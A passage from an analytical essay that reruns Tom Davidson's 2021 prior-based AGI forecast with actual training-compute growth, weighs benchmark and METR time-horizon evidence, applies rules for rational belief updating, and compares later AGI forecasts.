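| Fivefold to 2030, then twofold | 8.8 | 10.4% | 4.6 | 5.7% |
| Fivefold to 2036 | 11.2 | 11.7% | 7.0 | 7.1% |
| Fivefold to 2036, researchers growing 21% a year | 11.2 | 12.6% | 7.0 | 7.9% |

In every row except the top one, the forecasts from the end of 2026 start from Grok 4's level, regardless of what that row assumed for earlier years.

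The correction also changes the range around the estimate only a little. Davidson's low-end inputs give compute rules no weight, so an error about compute could not have affected his 1%. His high-end inputs, which combine a first-trial probability of 1/100, a late start for most rules and a $100 billion run, produce 18%. Replacing that run with fivefold growth raises the result to 22%.

Using fewer virtual successes doesn't bring the rerun down to the original forecast either. Davidson reports that using 0.5 instead of 1 lowers his central result from 7.3% to 6.6%. The same change lowers the rerun with fivefold growth from 11.7% to about 10%, because a smaller number makes every past failure count for more.

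### The forecast from the end of 2026

Davidson expected that some readers in 2021 would want to rule out AGI in the next few years because AI systems were clearly not close to it, which his isolated forecaster could not know. He suggested that these readers condition the model on no AGI by 2025, which lowered his estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Spreading his compute growth evenly over the sixteen years gives 5.0% for the same calculation. The difference probably comes from how his online tool distributes that growth.

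AGI by his definition did not arrive by 2025, so his published model would now give the 4.6% figure. With actual compute, the chance by 2036 rises to 7.7% if the largest run at the end of 2025 was Grok 4's and growth continues at fivefold a year. One more year without AGI lowers that to 7.1%, and at the more plausible 2.5-fold growth it is 5.2%.

These figures are lower than the 2021 forecasts partly because they cover ten years instead of sixteen. The average chance per year has risen, from about 0.5% between 2021 and 2036 on Davidson's central inputs to about 0.7% with fivefold growth from the end of 2026.

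Under this formula, compute that has already been used without producing AGI lowers the forecast. The 3.2 orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and Grok 4 count as more than 700 further failed trials. An unreported larger run would lower the forecast again. If the largest run had secretly kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would reach about 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 6.9% instead of 7.1%, assuming the same growth from then on. Someone watching the field would probably find it odd to lower their estimate after learning that laboratories had trained models ten times larger than anyone knew. They would want to know what those models could do, which the isolated forecaster is not allowed to consider.

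### Why seven million times more compute adds four points

The result changes little mainly because the calculation counts compute on a logarithmic scale. Each trial is a 1% increase in compute rather than a fixed number of operations, so seven million times more compute in 2036 means only 2.6 times as many trials between 2020 and 2036.

Counting each operation as a separate chance at AGI would have made a forecaster almost sure that AGI would or would not arrive by 2036, based entirely on a guess about spending fifteen years ahead. The exchange-rate rule gives even odds of AGI at about 1.4 × 10³³ FLOP. If those odds are kept and every operation beyond GPT-3's total has the same chance of producing AGI, Davidson's $1 billion run implies a 0.0005% chance by 2036, and fivefold growth implies 97%.

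Davidson chose percentage steps for researchers to avoid this kind of false precision, and his reason is stronger for compute. At fivefold annual growth, compute rises by two orders of magnitude in less than three years, so a rule based on absolute compute would have placed AGI's arrival in a window of about three years. His forecast is insensitive to compute growth largely because he declined to use such a rule. He also cites diminishing returns to research investment, which support the same choice.

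Davidson's rules respond weakly to growth in training compute because they spread the probability over a very wide range of a logarithmic scale. Reaching even odds takes 27 orders of magnitude of growth in compute under the exchange-rate rule and 20 under the evolutionary one. Few forecasters who thought directly about training compute would have spread their beliefs so widely. Davidson got the 27 by converting a judgement about calendar years, so the width reflects how little he claimed to know about technologies in general.

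Past failures weaken the response further. The exchange-rate rule counts 17.7 orders of magnitude as failed attempts, and without them fivefold growth would give 29% instead of 20%. Past failures also reduce the weight on any rule under which AGI should probably have arrived already, so the weight on lifetime learning falls from 10% of the mixture to 6.7% by the end of 2020.

Davidson's weights limit how much compute growth can raise the forecast. After 2020 the compute rules have a combined weight of 28%, and the calendar-year and researcher rules add 3.4 points regardless of the size of training runs. Even unlimited compute by 2036 would raise the mixture's probability of AGI only to about 32%, so revising the compute forecast could not have brought it to 50% without changing the weights.

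Under a single rule that adds compute and researcher-years together, the probability of AGI rises moderately, from 12% on Davidson's central inputs to 20% with fivefold growth, or to 16% if AGI has an initial 10% chance of being impossible. This rule avoids the ceiling because it doesn't require choosing which input is the real one.

### Choices that would have made the forecast respond more

The next table changes the compute part of the mixture. The first seven rows keep a 30% weight on each of calendar years, researcher-years and compute, and 10% on AGI being impossible. The last two rows remove the calendar-year and researcher-year rules and give their weight to compute.

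| Compute part of the mixture | From 2021, $1 billion run | From 2021, fivefold growth | From the end of 2026, fivefold growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson's three rules | 7.4% | 11.7% | 7.1% |
| Exchange rate only, X = 5 | 5.8% | 8.6% | 5.3% |
| Exchange rate only, X = 1 | 6.1% | 8.0% | 4.9% |
| All four compute rules, equally | 7.6% | 13.1% | 8.3% |
| Evolutionary only | 8.5% | 14.2% | 8.6% |
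| X = 1, counted from 10²¹ FLOP | 13.2% | 19.6% | 10.7% |
| Log-uniform only | 9.6% | 19.7% | 13.0% |
| Davidson's three rules, with 90% of the weight | 12.0% | 25.2% | 15.8% |
| Log-uniform, with 90% of the weight | 17.1% | 44.2% | 31.7% |

Setting X to 1 makes a doubling of compute worth as much as a doubling of research. On its own, this rule gives a 16% chance of AGI by 2036 with a $1 billion run and 33% with fivefold growth. As in Davidson's own test, though, its weight drops sharply, from 30% to 12%, because AGI did not arrive by 2020. With fivefold growth, the mixture gives a lower chance than it does at X = 5.

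If the same rule starts its count at 10²¹ FLOP, as the evolutionary rule does, nearly all the failures disappear, the rule keeps most of its weight, and the forecast with fivefold growth reaches about 20%. Before counting any failures, a forecaster using this version would give even odds of AGI by about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Grok 4 has exceeded. But runs up to GPT-3's size had failed to produce AGI by 2021, so a forecaster who adopted this version then would have given about a 29% chance of AGI by the time a run reached Grok 4's size. The absence of AGI is therefore only mild evidence against the rule.

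A later start date matters for the compute rule but has little effect on the others. Davidson found that starting the calendar-year and researcher rules in 2000 raised his central result only from 7.3% to 7.4%. With fivefold growth in compute, the same change raises the mixture from 11.7% to 12.0%.

The log-uniform rule changes most with the actual compute, because it has an end point. When compute passes through part of its range without producing AGI, the probability for that part moves to the rest. Each new order of magnitude added about 4.4 percentage points to the probability of AGI in 2021, and adds about 5.2 after Grok 4. The exchange-rate rule has no end point, and under it failure makes the next order of magnitude less promising, so the figure has dropped from 2.2 points to 2.0. Compute growth without AGI since 2020 should therefore have made a forecaster more hopeful about the next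 tenfold increase under the first rule and slightly less hopeful under the second.

Davidson included the log-uniform rule when he averaged the four compute rules to get 15%, but left it out of the central mixture. Giving the four rules equal shares of the compute weight would have raised his published estimate by only about 0.2 points. With fivefold growth, the same change raises the forecast by 1.4 points. This was the easiest way to make the estimate respond more to compute, and it required only what was already in his report.

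Whether Davidson should have gone further depends on what an isolated forecaster is allowed to know. The end point rests on a biological estimate, which he allowed as an exception and used sparingly. Someone willing to rely on that exception has a fair case for 20% with fivefold growth. Reaching 44% also requires believing that training compute is the only input that matters, and few people in 2021 were anywhere near 90% confident of that.

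### When attempts begin to count

Much of this sensitivity depends on which past training runs count as real attempts at AGI. The complaint that a "first trial" of AGI has no clear meaning is more serious here than for the calendar-year forecast, where it did little damage because one can restate that forecast as a belief about the first hundred years. The exchange-rate rule begins with a training run of about 650,000 operations, which cost one dollar at 1956 prices. Nobody learned anything about the difficulty of AGI from such a run failing to produce it. About 15 of the 17.7 orders of magnitude that the rule counts as failures lie below 10²¹ FLOP.

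The history of the electric light supports both sides. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made a light bulb however many of them had tried, so an observer could have learned nothing from their failures about the prospects in 1870. By then the materials and the theory were in place, several people had built working bulbs, and a commercial one was close to inevitable. A constant chance of success per attempt describes that history badly, but it describes Thomas Edison's own search for a filament quite well, because he tested a long series of materials with little reason to expect more from the next than from the last.

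Davidson replies that one can choose a later start. Someone who thinks AGI was out of reach for the field's first ten years can count from 1966. He admits that this is crude, because the chance would not jump from nothing to its full value in a single year. Counting calendar years from 1966 gives 4.3% instead of 4.2%, but a later start matters much more for compute. If the exchange-rate rule keeps its 27 orders of magnitude for even odds but starts at 10²¹ FLOP, fivefold growth gives 27% instead of 20%. With all the compute weight on this version, the mixture gives 12.4% instead of 8.6%.

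Choosing when to start counting failures requires some idea of what it takes to build AGI. The threshold of 10²¹ FLOP is based on the assumption that AGI needs at least a brain-sized program. A forecaster who put the threshold at GPT-3's level would count no failures before 2020, and one who put it high enough would count none even now. Forecasters can't use the outside view to choose among these thresholds, and for the compute rules the choice matters about as much as the growth of compute.

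### Twelve more orders of magnitude

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, made an argument in March 2021 that leads to much higher numbers. He asked what researchers could build with 2020 methods and twelve orders of magnitude more compute, and judged that they could probably build transformative AI. Anyone who agrees must put most of their probability on the compute needed for transformative AI falling within twelve orders of magnitude above the training runs of the time. Counting from GPT-3, that range extends to 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

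Davidson's rules give much lower probabilities of AGI over the same twelve orders of magnitude. The exchange-rate rule gives 21%, lifetime learning 25%, the evolutionary rule 35% and the log-uniform rule 53%. The disagreement is not about how fast compute would grow, since the thought experiment takes the compute as given.

An illustrative rule could give an 80% chance of AGI within the twelve orders of magnitude, spread evenly. The 80% is not Kokotajlo's figure. Each order of magnitude then adds 6.7 points, three times as much as under the exchange-rate rule, because so little of the probability goes to the distant range. With fivefold growth, this rule alone gives 75% by 2036. Putting all of Davidson's compute weight on it gives a mixture of 30%, compared with 11.7% for Davidson's own rules.

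Grok 4 used 3.2 of the twelve orders of magnitude. The illustrative rule gave about a 21% chance that AGI would exist by then, so AGI's absence is weak evidence against the rule. The rule now gives a 59% chance of AGI by 2036 if compute grows fivefold a year from the end of 2026, or 34% if it grows 2.5-fold a year. A mixture with 30% of its initial weight on the rule gives 20% and 12% for the same growth rates. Unlike Davidson's central estimate, these forecasts change a great deal with the pace of compute growth, so anyone who accepted Kokotajlo's reasoning needed a good forecast of spending.

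The two approaches allow a forecaster different evidence. Answering Kokotajlo's question requires knowing what the methods of 2020 could do and having an opinion about how they would behave at a larger scale. Davidson's forecaster has never heard of those methods and cannot tell whether twelve orders of magnitude are a lot or a little. For that forecaster, a wide spread and a forecast that hardly moves when the compute arrives are both reasonable. Someone who had read about GPT-3 in 2021 could have narrowed the range with evidence that Davidson had deliberately set aside.

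## Capability gains, the evidence the priors left out

Davidson set aside all evidence about how AI research works and what it has achieved. His forecaster cannot extrapolate progress, compare AI systems with people, or even rule out AGI before 2023 on the grounds that the best systems were still some way from it. Apart from the biological compute rules, the forecaster also cannot use estimates of the computation AGI requires, comparisons between AI systems and the brain, AI researchers' opinions, or claims about physical limits or theorems from computer science.

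He excluded this evidence because interpreting it takes a great deal of judgement. Experts disagree about how far research has come towards AGI since 1956, and he wanted to know what was reasonable to believe before taking a side. Someone who starts at 5% can then ask whether everything else they know points higher, lower or in no clear direction.

Davidson also described when this procedure is a waste of effort. Nobody needs a prior for the release date of the next iPhone once the company has announced it. Nor does anyone need one to predict when a chip will hold a given number of transistors, because that number has risen steadily and one can extend the trend. A prior is useful only when the evidence it leaves out is unreliable or uninformative. Whether he was right to leave out capabilities therefore depends on how informative they were to a forecaster in 2021, and the answer may be different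 for someone using his prior now.

### The adjustments Davidson expected

Davidson briefly considers in an appendix how other evidence should change the forecast. In 2021 he thought the state of the technology should lower it for the next few years. AI systems beat people in many narrow domains, and some showed possible signs of generality, but none came close to being a good parent, running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research. He thought progress was fast, but too slow to close this gap within a few years. How much to lower the forecast, and for how long, depends on the size of the gap, the speed and steadiness of progress, and one's confidence in these judgements.

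Davidson thought the forecast should also be raised because surveys of experts and Cotra's model both gave higher probabilities for the coming decades than his report did. The evidence from economic history was mixed. AGI might speed up economic growth, but American income per person has grown at a strikingly constant rate for 150 years, which is a reason to doubt that growth will soon speed up. Several models of long-run world output nevertheless predict much faster growth this century. Davidson put no numbers on any of these adjustments.

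Davidson also admitted a weakness that doesn't involve the evidence his method excluded. People join a research field partly because it is going well, so rapid growth in the number of AI researchers is a sign of progress. None of his researcher rules models this; they only count the new researchers' work as extra trials.

The same objection applies to training compute, probably more strongly. Developers presumably raised their spending after GPT-3 because they liked what earlier runs had produced. A forecaster who saw only the spending could have guessed that something was working, but in Davidson's formula that spending counts only as more failed trials.

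### Forecasts fixed in 2021

Five months after Davidson published his report, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest to predict progress on four benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed questions. Between 60 and 70 forecasters took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays people according to their accuracy. They predicted the best score that any AI system would reach by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* compares the first year's forecasts with the results.

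| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | Mathematics competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising what happens in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

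The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened, and the forecasters expected it to reach 52% in 2025. It came within two points of that three years early. Steinhardt had found even the 2025 forecast surprisingly high, and he suspects most machine-learning researchers would have predicted slower progress than the forecasters did. The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges.

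Some of the error may have come from the contest's design, since the average payout was only about $80 per benchmark and the platform limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, which could enter any distribution. The June 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of that group's forecast for 2026.

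A reader made the more serious objection that the forecasters should have allowed for a much wider range of results. Scores on new benchmarks can rise quickly. On Lambada, an older language test, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. In 2021, as the reader recalled, researchers had tried only GPT-2 and GPT-3 on MATH, and had not yet asked the models to write out their reasoning or taken the most common of several answers. Both techniques can raise a score without additional training, so the objection also weakens MATH as evidence about compute.

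Later forecasts were closer. In mid-2022 Steinhardt registered his own predictions for the following summer. He reported in *AI forecasting two years in* that the MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked survey forecasts for five tests of skills used in AI research. The median forecast was almost exact on two, too high on one and too low on two. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, forecasters expected 62% and the best system reached 82%.

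The pace of progress was thus surprising mainly in 2021 and 2022. Someone who raised their forecast of AGI then because progress was faster than expected should not raise it again each year that progress continues at the new pace.

### From minutes to hours

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measures ability in units of human time because scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which the system is expected to succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR estimates this by timing people on a set of software tasks and having each model attempt each task about eight times. It then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.

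*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Growth has since been faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, although METR later corrected its method and lowered recent figures by up to 20%. In spring 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and reported a horizon of at least 16 hours. That is more than 270 times GPT-4's horizon three years earlier, or a doubling about every four and a half months. The compute of the largest known training run grew only about 25-fold between GPT-4 and Grok 4.

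METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using. The scale is also uneven for shorter tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes were hardly easier for AI than tasks taking them thirty. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was near the bottom of the two-to-thirty-minute range, so the first tenfold increase after it represents less progress than the later ones.

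The post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* estimates that time horizons have grown about tenfold a year since 2024, up from threefold before. It expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for solving problems) takes up a large share of compute spending.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra lists that model at 167. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. The points are hard to interpret on their own, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times in five. By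 that rule, the 17-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra corresponds to a roughly tenfold increase in time horizon.

Both measures depend on tests hard enough to separate the best systems, and such tests soon become too easy. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In Epoch AI's survey, the best score rose from 2% at the time of the forecast to 40.7% at the end of 2025. FrontierMath's hardest tier appeared in July 2025, when the best system solved about 5% of that tier's problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and that Epoch AI now regards the tier as saturated. A saturated test cannot measure how far a system's ability exceeds what the hardest questions require.

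### The case that general ability is coming early

The growth in training compute from GPT-3 to Grok 4 covered only about an eighth of the 27 orders of magnitude that Davidson's exchange-rate rule requires for even odds of AGI. Over that period, AI systems went from failing most school competition problems to solving nearly all of a test that professional mathematicians wrote to be very hard. They also improved at programming, computer security and using ordinary software, mostly through the same general training methods. If ability is a fair guide to the distance remaining, AGI is probably fewer orders of magnitude of compute away than the rule implies.

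A 16-hour horizon would reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, after seven doublings. At four and a half months per doubling, that would take less than three years. This extrapolation assumes that the trend continues and that a year-long software task is a good stand-in for the other things people do.

The price condition in Davidson's definition is unlikely to delay AGI for long once a system is capable enough. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

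AI systems now also contribute to AI research, and none of Davidson's three inputs counts this work. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very unsure of that share. If METR is right, the researcher rule understates the effort that goes into AI, because it counts only people.

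Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR thought most useful. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any acceleration since then look larger than it is. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the study as a sign that AI may soon improve itself without people, but he notes that the acceleration is clear only if one includes Anthropic's unreleased models. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

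These gains are stronger evidence against Davidson's wide spread of probability than for his choice of training compute as the input. The training compute of the best models grew little after GPT-4, yet the top score on Epoch AI's index rose by 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Better methods, more experiments and training on problems with checkable answers must account for much of that rise. A forecaster could accept that AGI is closer than the prior implies and still doubt that larger training runs will produce it.

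### Uneven abilities and whole jobs

AGI in Davidson's sense has to be good even at the things AI currently does worst. An average over many benchmarks can rise for years while a few necessary abilities hardly improve.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether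 a new research direction was a good choice.

A sceptic could cite a version of Davidson's model in which AGI requires several independent achievements. It applies Laplace's rule to each achievement, counting from 1956. If two achievements were still missing in 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%, and if three were missing it is 0.8%. These figures don't depend on how many of the others AI had already managed, because success at one independent task gives no information about the next.

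He calls the assumption of independence aggressive, and the gains since 2021 make it harder to believe because similar training improved many abilities at once. But judgement could be an exception if the training that produced the other gains depends on answers that a computer can check. People who interpret these results differently seem to disagree mainly about whether the same methods will work for the remaining abilities.

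AI also performs worse in real work than on benchmarks. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published on the use of AI in their own research. At Google, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes. At OpenAI the figure was about 16 minutes, after he raised it to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Naam also found that the time horizon for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

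Part of the gap comes from how METR measures time. Its testers are skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the field might finish the same task up to ten times faster. Staff may also trust a better model with harder or vaguer tasks, which would hold its success rate down even as it improved. Neither effect seems likely to explain a factor of 33, and the rest probably reflects real difficulties with work that has unclear goals.

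People also still supervise most of this work. Anthropic's staff told METR that their research advances mainly with AI's help and that AI has made few fully autonomous contributions so far, though METR saw signs that such contributions would soon matter more. At OpenAI, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Among Davidson's four examples of what AI could not do in 2021, progress is easiest to see in scientific research, but even there AI falls short of his definition.

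### How far the gains should move a forecast

How much these gains should raise a forecast of AGI depends on how likely they would have been if AGI were still far off. Davidson's mixture gives roughly a 5% chance of AGI by 2036, starting from the end of 2026 and assuming realistic compute growth. In 1,000 possible histories that match this forecast, AGI arrives by 2036 in 50, and later or never in the other 950. If gains as fast as those since 2021 occur in 80% of the 50, that is 40 histories.

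If 40% of the second group also have such gains, that adds 380 histories. AGI then arrives by 2036 in 40 of the 420 histories with fast gains, or 9.5%. The table shows the results for other values.

| Chance of such gains if AGI comes after 2036 or never | Histories with fast gains but no AGI by 2036 | Revised chance of AGI by 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 760 | 5% |
| 40% | 380 | 9.5% |
| 10% | 95 | 30% |
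| 4% | 38 | 51% |

Reaching even odds from this starting point requires believing that gains like these would almost never happen unless AGI followed within ten years. One reason to doubt this is that computers beat the world chess champion in 1997 without coming close to general ability. Another is that researchers tend to build tests with checkable answers, the kind that current training suits best. But chess programs could only play chess, while today's models have improved across many subjects at once, which makes the 80% in the first row hard to defend. Values between 10% and 40% seem reasonable and raise the forecast two- to sixfold.

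MATH, FrontierMath, the time horizons and Epoch AI's index all reflect the same improvement in the same models, so applying a separate increase for each would count that progress several times. The calculation should also include the weak results on judgement. If those results are twice as likely when AGI is far off as when it is near, the 30% in the third row falls to about 17%.

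## Judging an 8% forecast before its deadline

Davidson's forecast runs to the end of 2036, so nobody can score it yet. Even the final outcome will settle little, because events with an 8% chance happen about one time in twelve. For now, we can examine the part of the period that has already passed, and whether well-informed people have changed their minds by more than we would expect if 8% was a reasonable forecast.

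The absence of AGI from 2021 to 2025 is weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy. Davidson's published estimate falls from 8.0% to 4.6% if AGI does not arrive by the end of 2025, which implies that he gave it a 3.6% chance of arriving by then and a 96% chance of not arriving. Someone who in 2021 gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2025 gave it an 80% chance of not arriving, so those five years favour Davidson over that person by a ratio of only 1.2.

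### How far an 8% belief should move

A forecaster who knows that next year's evidence will raise their forecast should raise it today. A rational forecaster's possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is, must therefore average out to the present one. In 2021, Davidson's prior implied a 3.6% chance that AGI would exist by the end of 2025, which would make the probability 100%, and a 96.4% chance that it would not, which would lower the probability to 4.6%. The weighted average is 8%, the same as the 2021 forecast.

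The rule limits how often an 8% forecast can rise to 50%. An 8% forecast implies that AGI arrives by 2036 in 80 of 1,000 possible histories. If the forecaster is well calibrated, AGI arrives by 2036 in at least half of the histories in which their probability ever reaches 50%, so there can be at most 160 such histories. Someone whose overall view really is 8% therefore has at most a 16% chance of ever reaching 50%. By the same reasoning, a forecaster at probability p has at most a p/q chance of ever reaching a higher probability q.

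| Forecast today | Greatest chance of ever reaching 20% | Greatest chance of ever reaching 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (bottom of Davidson's range) | 5% | 2% |
| 8% (his central estimate) | 40% | 16% |
| 18% (top of his range) | 90% | 36% |

The real chance is usually below these limits. It equals 16% only if the forecast passes through exactly 50% in every case where AGI arrives. If the evidence comes in jumps that take the forecast past 50%, to 70% on average, the limit falls to 8/70, or about 11%.

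Davidson's colleague Joe Carlsmith gave the general rule in his 2023 essay "Predictable updating about AI risk", writing that you should never think there is more than a 1/x chance that your probability will rise x-fold. He was writing about people who expect to worry more about AI once they see stronger systems. He argued that if they can already predict that change, they should make it now.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned the same idea into a statistical test in "Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating" (2021). They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p) and movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability. On average, a rational person's movement must equal the uncertainty they lose. Suppose a forecaster stays at 8% until 2036 and then learns the answer. The squared change is 0.92² in 8% of cases and 0.08² in the rest, which averages 0.074,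 the same as the initial uncertainty of 0.08 × 0.92. A forecaster who has moved to 50% still has 0.25 of uncertainty to lose, more than three times what they began with.

The test needs many sequences of forecasts, since any one person may have met a one-in-six surprise. AI forecasters are a poor sample because they all watch the same few models improve. If fifty of them raise their forecasts in the same month, they may all be responding to the same piece of evidence.

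### Why the limit constrains a prior less

The 16% limit applies to a person who forms each belief from all the evidence they have. Davidson's isolated forecaster lacked the evidence about GPT-3 that was public in March 2021. A reader might have accepted the 8% then, raised it to 20% on learning about GPT-3, and reached 50% in 2026. Only the second revision would be a response to new events. From 20%, the chance of reaching 50% is at most 40%, so that rise would not be very surprising.

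The limit still applies, more loosely, to the isolated forecaster. Before leaving isolation, this person should have thought it at most 16% likely that everything they were about to learn, about the past and the future, would raise their forecast to 50%. But a rise to 50% would reflect all the news since 1956, so we could not use it to determine whether Davidson had misjudged compute after 2021. It is also unclear whether someone who started from his prior should be at 50% today. Under most plausible assumptions, updating on the capability gains alone gives a figure well below that.

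A better test is a published overall judgement by someone who had read the prior. Karnofsky, the chief executive of Open Philanthropy when Davidson wrote, described his in the discussion that began with *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a December 2025 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. In November 2021 Karnofsky had given transformative AI by 2036 a chance of "at least 10%", and could sympathise with someone who said 40% or 50%. He now puts the chance above 50%, even by about 2031.

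He stated only a minimum probability in 2021, so we can't tell how surprised he should be by the change in his view. If his real figure was 10%, he had at most a 20% chance of ending up at 50%, and if it was 25%, he had at most a 50% chance. He accepts that his earlier view may count as a bad forecast, depending on how foreseeable the change was. Cotra's numbers are easier to test. Between 2020 and 2022, she raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. In 2020, she should have thought she had at most a 43% chance of ever reaching 35%. The increase corresponds to evidence about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it does not.

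### Later forecasts and what they count as AGI

Since 2021, forecasters have published many dates for quite different events. Cotra defines transformative AI as software that would raise world economic growth about tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. This condition is demanding, and one participant in the 2025 discussion still had a median of about 2045 for it. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that Cotra's best guess in her 2020 report was 18% by 2036, with 2% on conservative and 45% on aggressive assumptions. Her range was wider than Davidson's 1% to 18%.

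Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will be at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a higher standard of ability than Davidson's, but it has no price condition. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel when most panellists will agree that AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on the "first general AI system", which has to assemble a model car and pass a long adversarial Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human.

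The largest source on academic opinion is a survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that the median answer moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two rounds a year apart. The surveyed researchers put the full automation of labour in 2116, 69 years later. Much of that gap must come from how they read the questions.

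The lowest well-argued estimate comes from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in Open Philanthropy's contest for critiques of its views. The paper's definition requires AI and robots that do nearly all valuable work at the cost of human labor and are already deployed at scale.

| Forecast | What it covers | Probability or date |
| --- | --- | --- |
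| Davidson, 2021 | Software that does virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no higher cost | 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 |
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | 15% by 2036, median 2050 |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, median 2040 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | Cheap AI and robots doing nearly all valuable work | 0.4% by 2043 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines that outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 |
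| Lifland, July 2025 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2033 |
| Karnofsky, December 2025 | Transformative AI | Over 50% by about 2031 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | AI better than strong professionals in every non-physical occupation | 80% by 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | AI that passes several tests, including a robotic one | Median October 2032 |

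The institute's panel looks closer to Davidson than its median year suggests. It gave an 80% chance by 2100, with half of that before 2050. That comes to about 40% by 2050, so its figure for 2036 must be lower. The panel's superforecasters gave a median year of 2047 instead of 2050. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

Metaculus has a date 18 years earlier than the panel's, and differences in definition cannot explain the gap. The Metaculus definition includes a robotic task, which should make the event harder to achieve and the date later. A participant in the 2025 discussion pointed out that Metaculus draws many of its users from people who already worry about AI risk. Sarma and colleagues also find that definitions explain only part of the disagreement, since people with the same training and the same data often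 reach very different dates.

For Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, the definition matters a great deal. They multiply ten conditional probabilities:

| Step, by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier steps |
| --- | --- |
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| It costs under $25 an hour to run | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots exist | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow massively | 46% |
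| Regulation does not stop it | 70% |
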